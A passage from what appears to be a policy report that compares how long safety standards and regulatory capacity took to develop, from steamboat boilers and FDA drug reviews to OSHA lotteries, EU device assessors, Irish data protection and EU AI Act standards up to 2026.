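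The economists then tested whether the laws had made any difference beyond this trend by relating explosion rates to time, the age of the fleet, crowding, and a marker for the years after each law. The marker for 1838 was never significant. The marker for 1852 was, and its size implies about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than the trend alone would have produced. Extending the earlier pattern without the law gives a predicted 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, when the actual rate was 0.0022. The predicted rate for 1860 was 0.0037, still above the actual rate in 1853. By this estimate, the law brought the improvement in safety forward by more than seven years.

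The estimate comes from a first draft with only 36 yearly observations, and the doctor pump, which spread at about the same time as the law, could also explain the effect. But the economists found no significant effect when they tested for one at 1848 and 1850, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely.

Researchers disagree about which part of the law worked. Mashaw credits the permanent inspectors and their power to write rules and withhold licences, while Langlois and colleagues especially credit the hydrostatic test. The paid inspectors and the test began on the same day, so the data cannot separate their effects. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have saved more people than federal rules. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, but the government printed 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report, which summarised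 it.

The new service also insisted on an unreliable safety device. The law required plugs of a metal alloy that would melt and release steam if a boiler became too hot. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, follows one such device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats, while chemists were still trying to make an alloy that melted at the right temperature. Engineers on the boats called the guards "humbug" and resisted them until the Treasury gave up in the early 1860s. The government had the will and the inspectors to enforce the requirement, but it did not have a reliable alloy.

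### Boilers on land

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had a code for testing boilers by 1884, but no state had to use it.

*Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903) describes how the boiler makers' association itself pressed federal inspectors to update their rules. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its laws in 1908. In 1911 Edward Meier, a boiler manufacturer who was by then ASME's president, proposed a national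 code. Earlier attempts to standardise boilers had been less successful, according to Invention & Technology, but a committee of manufacturers, users and officials completed the code. The 1914 edition appeared in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages, according to ASME, and most American states later wrote the code into law.

The engineers needed only four years to agree on a national code for a machine that factories had used for generations, and for most of those generations no legislature had asked for one. Lack of knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle. Meier's campaign also suggests that an industry can want a standard, perhaps because one national code is easier to build to than many local ones.

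### Cars before and after 1966

Americans owned about eight million cars by 1920, but the federal government set no safety standards for them until 1967. Researchers developed much of the necessary knowledge in between. In 1942, Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls from great heights, which showed that a body can survive a violent stop if the force is spread over a larger area and a longer time. Researchers at Cornell University applied this to car crashes in the 1950s, and the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote voluntary standards for parts, including seat belts. Carmakers mostly sold belts as optional extras and blamed accidents on drivers.

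Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the car industry's safety record. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which became law that September, required the government to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967 and to base them on existing ones. The new safety agency issued about twenty by the deadline, and most took effect at the start of 1968. The country had gone nearly half a century without federal standards, but the agency wrote them in less than five months because engineers had already done most of the work in the existing standards.

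The death rate followed much the same pattern as on the rivers. Langlois and colleagues reproduce figures showing that deaths per million vehicle miles fell from 0.182 in 1923–27 to 0.055 in 1967, a drop of about 70% before any federal standard applied. The rate fell by 39% in the ten years after 1967, compared with 8% in the ten years before. The standards and the lower national speed limit of 1974 probably both contributed to the faster decline.

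A lack of measurement did delay one rule. The agency wanted cars to protect people who did nothing to protect themselves, for instance with airbags, and planned to test this with crash dummies. Chrysler and other carmakers sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not described the dummy precisely enough to make the test objective. The agency specified a better dummy about a year later, in 1973, but political disputes delayed the rule for about eleven more years. Successive administrations postponed, adopted and cancelled it until the Transportation Department issued a lasting version in 1984.

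### Nanomaterials and recombinant DNA

Nanomaterials contain particles about 1 to 100 nanometres across, and by the mid-2000s manufacturers were putting them in sunscreens, textiles and coatings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) writes the test guidelines that let its member countries accept one another's data on chemical safety. It set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006, and the members began testing common ones with existing methods.

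Many of those methods needed changes. A standard test of whether a chemical poisons fish assumes that the chemical dissolves, but nanoparticles can clump together and sink. When they do, the laboratory doesn't know what dose the fish received. The first OECD guideline specifically for nanomaterials, on how well particles stay dispersed in water, came out in October 2017. One for measuring particle size followed in 2022.

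Missing knowledge caused much of this delay, but not all of it. Before the OECD adopts a method, several laboratories must run it and get matching results, and this work needs funding. In 2017 European governments and the European Commission started the Malta Initiative to find money and experts for the missing methods. Political interest was moderate, since no nanomaterial had caused a disaster on the scale of the Moselle. The EU nevertheless began to require specific safety data on nanomaterials in January 2020, before all the methods were ready.

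Biologists working with recombinant DNA had even less data and moved much faster. The technique joins genes from different organisms and copies them inside bacteria. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues demonstrated it in 1973, and scientists at a conference that summer asked for a study of the hazards. In a July 1974 letter, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. About 140 people discussed the principles at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter.

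The NIH ranked the dangers of recombinant DNA experiments by judgement, because nobody had measured them. It matched each rank to precautions that laboratories already used for infectious microbes, from ordinary good practice up to sealed facilities. For some experiments it also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, after evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

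This was easier than regulating steamboats. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on NIH money, and the scientists wanted guidelines so that they could restart their experiments. The NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants, without a new statute or a corps of inspectors. That power did not extend to private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to cover them in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The three-year lag is therefore the time it took to set a standard for publicly funded research, as no binding rule for everyone was ever adopted.

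### Post-quantum cryptography

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that now protects most internet traffic. NIST, whose standards federal agencies must follow, issued a formal call for replacements in December 2016. Researchers submitted 82 proposals, and 69 met the requirements. NIST published those 69 and invited anyone to try to break them, narrowing the field over several rounds. It chose four in July 2022 and published the first three finished standards on 13 August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call.

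The delay was useful because it gave researchers time to find weaknesses in the candidate schemes. Early in 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to break Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in about a weekend on a laptop. That summer, weeks after NIST had kept an encryption scheme called SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its weakest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had survived more than four years of public scrutiny. If NIST had moved faster, it might have standardised one of them, and agencies would have had to replace it.

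More staff at NIST might have shortened the paperwork, but could not have guaranteed that somebody would find those attacks sooner. Industry put up little resistance and the government was interested, but confidence that a test had been hard enough was scarce. Testers of AI models also lack this confidence when they cannot tell whether their tests have shown a model's full ability.

### Comparing the lags

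| Case | Wide use began | Formal start of work | First usable standard | Lag from wide use | Lag from formal start | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | about 1820 | 1830 | 1852 | about 32 years | 22 years | Missing knowledge to 1836, then lack of political interest |
| Factory boilers, US | about 1850 | 1911 | 1915 (1908 in Massachusetts) | about 65 years | 4 years | Lack of political interest |
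| Cars, US | about 1920 | September 1966 | January 1967 | about 47 years | under 5 months | Industry resistance and lack of political interest |
| Nanomaterials, OECD | about 2005 | 2006 | 2017 | about 12 years | 11 years | Missing knowledge, then money and laboratory time |
| Recombinant DNA, NIH | late 1970s | July 1974 | June 1976 | none | 23 months | Little delay |
| Post-quantum cryptography, NIST | threat known 1994, no capable machine by 2024 | December 2016 | August 2024 | none | 7 years 8 months | Missing knowledge |

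Decades passed before anyone with authority asked for a standard for cars or factory boilers, and the technical work then took four years or less. For nanomaterials and cryptography, the request came early but the science was slow. Europe's first AI standard took three years and five months from the Commission's request, which puts it between these groups, and that figure alone is not enough to tell which one it belongs to.

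A shortage of inspectors is not the main cause in any row. It mattered most under the 1838 Act, but Congress had created that shortage. These cases therefore give little support to the idea that governments with a clear mandate and a workable test wait long for staff. They do not rule it out for AI, because the inspectors of 1852 could be hired from the steamboat trade, at wages that a customs office could at least sometimes match.

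Six cases are too few for a meaningful average, and all of them are famous. People remember boilers because they exploded and Asilomar because it seemed to work. A technology that never needed a standard, or that harmed people for decades without anybody noticing, is unlikely to appear in such a list. Most of the cases are also American. The last column is a judgement about entangled causes, and another historian could reasonably classify a case differently. For example, owners who refuse to talk to investigators contribute to both missing knowledge and industry resistance, and legislators who hear mainly from those owners may look uninterested.

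The cases also suggest that a regulator can sometimes start before the science is complete, provided someone can correct the rules later. The NIH began with guesses and revised them within three years. The steamboat inspectors started asking Congress to amend their Act in 1853, but according to Mashaw, Congress had adopted none of their proposals by 1860.

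## Natural experiments in other regulated fields

Congress set up a proper steamboat inspectorate in 1852, but boatbuilders were fitting a better pump at about the same time, so nobody can be sure how many lives the inspectors saved. Natural experiments reduce this problem, especially when a lottery or a budget decision affects some firms and not others, because researchers can compare the two groups. Workplace safety offers the cleanest cases, because some regulators choose whom to inspect by lottery. In drug review, medical devices and data protection, staffing changed for a whole country or the whole EU at once, so researchers mostly have to compare one year with another.

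### Paying for more drug reviewers

American companies may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial results and approved it. From the 1970s onward, critics complained that this took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and hire reviewers with the money. In exchange, the FDA had to decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and within twelve months for the rest (ten from 1997). If it missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

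Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added, and the amount of money seemed to matter much more than its source. Staff numbers had been growing fast for about five years before the FDA began collecting user fees, because its federal funding had risen, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). Mark Fendrick, a senior author of the study, advised anyone who wanted faster reviews to "hire more people".

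Carpenter raises the main objection himself in *Commands and Estimates*, the statistical notes to the study. The study is observational, so it cannot fully separate the effect of staff from other changes in the same years. The notes also show that the size of the estimate depends on the form of the model. In five versions that allow for the company, the disease and the year, 100 extra staff were associated with a median approval time 2.4 to 6.0 months shorter, and the result was statistically significant in all five.

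A 1% increase in staff was associated with approval times 1.4% to 3.1% shorter. Sharing the same work among more people would shorten them by only about 1%. The effect can be larger when a queue is shrinking, because applications then spend less time waiting as well as less time under review. Something else, such as better applications, could also have sped up reviews. But staff time was probably the binding constraint on the speed of drug review in this period, because the FDA already had its legal powers and its reviewers knew what a good trial looked like.

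### Did faster reviews cost lives?

The 1992 law added deadlines as well as staff, and the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth and twelve times as high as in the eighth, a peak that did not exist before the law.

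They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of other drugs of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Difficult applications may take all the available time and would have caused more trouble anyway. The researchers allowed for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but they could not measure difficulty directly.

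An earlier version of this work, from 2008, started a public dispute. The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers, Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported, and FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. Fierce Pharma also reported that the agency's own data showed more withdrawals among such drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings and said that the FDA's records had missed some too. In his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.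 The 88 are also only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably counting different things.

Two studies from 2008 asked more broadly whether shorter drug reviews were associated with more harm, and they disagree. The economist Mary Olson analysed 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, in a study summarised by AHRQ, a US health research agency, in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious adverse reactions in the first two years on the market, and 11% more deaths. But Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, found no association over nearly the same period. They adjusted for how long a drug had been on sale abroad before its American launch, because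 foreign patients may reveal side effects first. They also adjusted for black-box warnings, which would hide part of the harm if hurried reviews caused some of those warnings.

Even if faster reviews did reduce safety somewhat, patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimated that the faster access due to the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000 life-years. If ordinary budget growth was already shortening reviews, as Carpenter and his co-authors argued in 2003, some of that gain was not due to the fees.

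The fee money also went mainly to speeding up drug reviews. By 2006, fees provided 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that staff growth had largely served to shorten reviews. It worried that limited resources would slow the detection of risks in drugs already on sale, which drug companies had little reason to fund.

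Deadlines may have this effect even when they are not set by statute. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge before salient dates such as the end of the year, with about 20% of approvals in December, and that drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects. The paper attributes this to regulators trying to finish pending work before these dates. Extra staff might reduce such rushing, provided their targets are not tightened at the same time.

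### Sending inspectors by lottery

Drug reviewers decide whether a product may be sold. Most inspectors visit businesses that are already operating, and the effect of a visit is harder to measure. Inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, so the workplaces they visit already have high injury rates. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden peak, whether or not anyone visits.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both difficulties by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had no random inspection, using data from 1996 to 2006. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell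 by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The economists found no sign of lost jobs or sales, and 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others.

The study used insurance claims because inspections do not affect them in the way they affect firms' own accident records. Levine (2012) told a US House subcommittee that inspections often make firms keep better records, so a firm's log can show more injuries after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

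The design's weak point is the comparison group. Cal/OSHA drew firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to pick matching firms themselves by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces the lottery had chosen. CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that grades research, rated the evidence "moderate" for these reasons, but noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

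A later study of the federal programme had the full lottery list. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to select inspection sites from 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the study, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at the selected workplaces over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of these workplaces, where serious injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 per inspection. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if inspections had no effect.

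The same team's published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. Part of the difference comes from the longer period. Another part probably comes from adjusting for inspections in the comparison group. OSHA inspected 24% of those workplaces within three years, which made the two groups more alike. The 3% is the safer figure because it was the result the researchers had committed in advance to reporting. Either figure suggests a good return on an inspection that cost OSHA about $3,400.

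*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used another feature of the same programme. OSHA put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff, so those just above and just below it were nearly alike except in their chance of an inspection. An inspection reduced injuries that led to absence, lighter duties or a job transfer by 1.6 per 100 full-time workers. Most of the effect came from factories outside the worst tenth. The estimate applies best to workplaces near the cutoff, so it is less informative about the most dangerous ones.

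OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). More inspectors would therefore probably prevent more injuries, but choosing targets better would also help. Their 2023 paper estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had visited the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most injuries. Visiting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

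### More visits, same pollution

Economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test the effect of more frequent inspections on a sample of 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. A random half of the plants received enough extra inspections to reach the prescribed minimum. An engineer and a scientist carried out each extra inspection together.

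Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator did not find more extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the limit, or impose costly penalties more often. Average pollution did not fall significantly.

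Duflo and colleagues (2018) attribute the weak result mainly to targeting. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on plants it suspected. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest could expect ten. In their model, an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most. An agency that hired more inspectors and let them choose which plants to visit would probably have done better than the experiment suggests, but how much better depends on the quality of that information.

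### Europe's shortage of medical device assessors

In the EU, all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 2010 it emerged that a French company had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, and in 2017 the EU replaced its rules with the stricter Medical Device Regulation. The new law required more clinical evidence and new certificates for devices already on sale, and every notified body had to apply for approval again under tougher criteria. Demand for assessments therefore rose while many notified bodies were still waiting for approval.

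The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, and the last of the old certificates were due to expire in May 2024. In November 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 of them were on course to expire. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others, if manufacturers applied in time. Notified bodies had long faced pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed, according to Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*.

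Output then rose, but soon levelled off. *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports figures from the notified bodies' association, whose members had issued 5,727 certificates by the end of 2023, 11,292 a year later and 16,453 by the end of 2025. The total's growth rate fell from about 97% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, but annual output was nearly steady, at 5,565 and 5,161 certificates.

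That may be too slow. Chen (2026), in *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027*, a guide for manufacturers, cites the Commission's survey for October 2025, which counted 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates. At 5,400 a year, clearing the gap of about 15,600 would take nearly three years, until roughly autumn 2028. This estimate is crude because the gap includes applications that notified bodies refused, and new applications keep arriving. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) most recently counted 53 notified bodies under the device and diagnostics rules, only one more than two surveys earlier.

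Yet manufacturers account for more of the time a certificate takes than notified bodies do. The Commission's August 2025 survey, which IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises, found that manufacturers held the file for 58% of the process on average and notified bodies for 42%. A typical certificate took 13 to 18 months. If notified bodies worked twice as fast, a 15-month process would be only about three months shorter. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal, at 39%, and GMP News' *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* also lists them as a cause of the heavy workload. Some of the manufacturers' time may reflect uncertainty about what the assessors want, which clearer guidance could reduce.

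The notified-body case has no comparison group, so nobody can say how many certificates additional assessors would have produced. The pandemic, the tougher evidence rules and manufacturers who waited until the last moment all contributed to the delays. The extension also gave manufacturers less reason to hurry. More than half of EU device companies have since reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY, reported by RAPS. Extra assessors would not have removed the cost of gathering clinical evidence. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, for example by ending the fixed five-year validity of certificates, which would spare notified bodies some repeat work.

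The EU's medical device rules are the closest precedent for the AI Act because the two laws share a legal design. Both set broad requirements, leave the detail to harmonised standards, and rely on notified bodies to check some products before sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 listed medical devices among the products whose AI components could need such a check, so some of the same organisations would do both jobs. The EU has also responded to shortages as it did for devices, by postponing the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The device case suggests that a postponement allows more time but does not necessarily add assessors. The comparison does not extend to general-purpose models, which need no notified body. A shortage of staff at the AI Office would not delay any of those models, so companies would have no reason to complain about it.

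### Ireland's bigger data protection budget

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It lets national authorities fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main European office leads the case. Google, Meta and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the technology industry.

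Ireland's Data Protection Commission had a budget of about €7.5 million in 2017 and was spending €29.4 million a year, with a staff of 280, by the time it asked for another €10 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). Its fines rose later. It first fined a large technology company in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. By the end of 2025 its GDPR fines totalled €4.04 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* reports that this is almost four times the total of France, which is second, and that Ireland imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines.

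Ireland's largest data protection fines owed a great deal to pressure from other countries, so funding alone does not explain the enforcement that followed about three years later. In December 2020 the Irish commission proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, took a binding decision in 2021, and the final fine that year was €225 million. The Irish draft decision of July 2022 on Meta's transfers of data to the United States contained no fine. The board required one, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 30% of the total it has imposed. The Irish regulator's staff investigated both cases, so capacity mattered, but hiring more of them would probably not have changed the proposed amounts. Ireland's defenders can reply that this was a legal disagreement about proportionate penalties and not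 a lack of will.

Location also explains much of Ireland's lead. Germany's federal and state authorities together employ several times as many people but have fined far less, because few of the largest technology companies have their main European office there. Total fines are a poor measure of effort. In 2025 Ireland imposed €530.8 million in fines, of which €530 million was a single penalty against TikTok, now under appeal. Across Europe, regulators issued about €1.2 billion in fines in 2025, roughly the same as the year before, according to Irish Tech News' *Ireland cements position as Europe's leading GDPR enforcer*.

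The ordinary caseload is a better indicator of whether staff are short. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% on 2024, and concluded 11,734, up 12%. That works out to about 94 cases concluded for every 100 received in 2024, and 73 in 2025. More staff would very likely help with that backlog, but it is less clear whether they would lead to more decisions against the biggest companies.

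The commission has argued for more money on these grounds. It compared its workforce with the 270 people the European Commission had working on a single law, the Digital Services Act, with a budget of €55 million. In the same correspondence, quoted in TheStory.ie's *DPC looked for extra €10 million in funding* (2025), officials complained of an "(unfair) narrative" about the commission in recent years. An agency facing criticism has an interest in blaming its budget, though its claim may still be true. Foxe reports in *Data Protection Commission asked for extra €4m in funding* that the commission also struggled to hire lawyers and technologists in competition with private companies. It hoped to have 320 staff by the end of 2025, but the Irish Times put the number at 280 that December.

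### When added capacity changed outcomes

Added staff made the clearest difference at the FDA, where similar cases were queued, the law was settled, and reviewers knew how to judge the evidence. In the four-limits model, staff time was by far the smallest limit. Workplace inspections also worked, because an inspector who finds a missing guard on a saw can require the employer to fit one. In Gujarat, inspectors made more visits, but the regulator had no better information and was no more willing to impose costly penalties, and pollution barely changed. Ireland falls in between, because its larger staff could prepare bigger cases, but other countries' authorities pushed for the penalties that made it Europe's leading enforcer.

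A shortage also has different political effects depending on when the check happens. If a product needs approval before sale, a slow regulator holds up companies and their customers, who press politicians for more staff or looser rules. American drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more reviewers, and Europe's device makers got more time to comply. If inspectors only check for violations afterwards, the employers they never visit have no reason to complain, so an agency can remain understaffed for decades. Most duties for general-purpose AI models are also checked afterwards.

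Some of this evidence will carry over to AI. Investigating AI companies takes lawyers and technical staff, and AI regulators will probably have even more trouble hiring them than Ireland has had. Targeting inspections is likely to matter less for frontier models, since only a handful of companies build them and regulators already know which ones to visit.

The drug and workplace results, however, depend on tests that all sides broadly accept. An FDA reviewer reads the results of controlled trials, and an inspector can see whether a saw has a guard. An AI regulator may have to rely on an evaluation whose result depends on how much effort testers put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Even an agency with enough staff to check every release could then clear dangerous models, and its approval might persuade buyers that they were safe. Hiring people to improve the tests would therefore help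 more than adding staff to run the existing ones.

Researchers would also struggle to measure the effect of any new AI inspectors, even if a government assigned inspections by lottery, because they would have no reliable count of harms to compare. Levine and his co-authors could detect a 9% fall in injuries because ordinary workplaces have accidents every year and insurers record them. The harms that most worry AI regulators, such as a major cyberattack carried out with a model's help, are rare, and incident databases rely largely on press reports.

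## Records of standard-setting for AI

Europe's first AI standard came 41 months after the Commission's request. The standards bodies' records are more useful than this total for explaining the delay, because they date each step of the work.

### From request to Official Journal

The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For AI, it sent one to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. A request names the legal requirements that the standards should cover and sets a deadline. The organisations may refuse a request, but CEN and CENELEC accepted this one.

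JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards body. Its working groups write by consensus, which in standards work means that no important group maintains a serious objection. This is less than unanimity but harder to reach than a majority. European Commission officials attend to explain the law, but they neither vote nor draft. The Commission put their number at seven in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

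When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, usually for twelve weeks, and anyone can comment. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote, which usually takes eight weeks. After publication, the Commission checks the text against the law, using a checklist that covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another tester could reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after that reference is published.

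The process commonly takes about three years, but some standards take far longer. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for over a decade. He also notes that makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body.

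### Forty-one months

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards by April 2025. In April 2025 Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that the two bodies did not expect to finish until 2026. The Commission nevertheless issued an updated request in June 2025 with a deadline of August 2025, which they missed.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft sent out for public enquiry, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the date the approval stage ended. The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

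| Step for EN 18286 | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Request to public enquiry | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 |
| Enquiry to approval | October 2025 to June 2026 | 8 |
| Approval to adoption of the final text | June to July 2026 | 1 |
| Adoption to reference in the Official Journal | July to October 2026 | 3 |

CEN and CENELEC therefore had a finished standard after about 38 months, and the Commission's check and the formalities took another three. The public first saw a draft after 29 months. The Commission had made its request early to save time, but for the first 14 months the committee had to work from a bill that politicians were still changing. The AI Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. The standard took 27 months from then, which is not slow by European norms.

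The 41 months are long compared with the pace of the technology. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, but for models released since 2023 the doubling time has been closer to four months. Over 41 months, task length would grow about 58-fold at the first rate and about 1,200-fold at the second. A test built around the models of May 2023 would probably have been far too easy by the time it gained legal effect.

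But EN 18286 contains no such test. A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control design, data, testing and complaints. These procedures do not go out of date whenever a model gets better at long tasks. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard helps mainly with Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. A company that follows the standard can presume that its procedures meet this requirement, but not that its product is accurate or secure. Many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, also need not use a frontier model.

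The comparison matters far more for general-purpose models, for which the Commission had requested no standards by October 2026. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first took another 41 months, that standard would gain legal effect in June 2030.

### The drafts in December 2026

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and by late October 2026 only quality management had a standard with legal effect. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site on standards, lists the numbers and titles of many of the others. CEN-CENELEC submitted the drafts *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for public enquiry in May.

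| Area requested | Main document | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Under development |
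| Robustness | No separate published standard | Under development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18283 on bias, prEN 18284 on datasets | Under development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development |

The committee has also published documents outside the ten areas, including, according to Luxembourg's list, a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Different experts may have written these, so they need not have delayed work on the ten areas.

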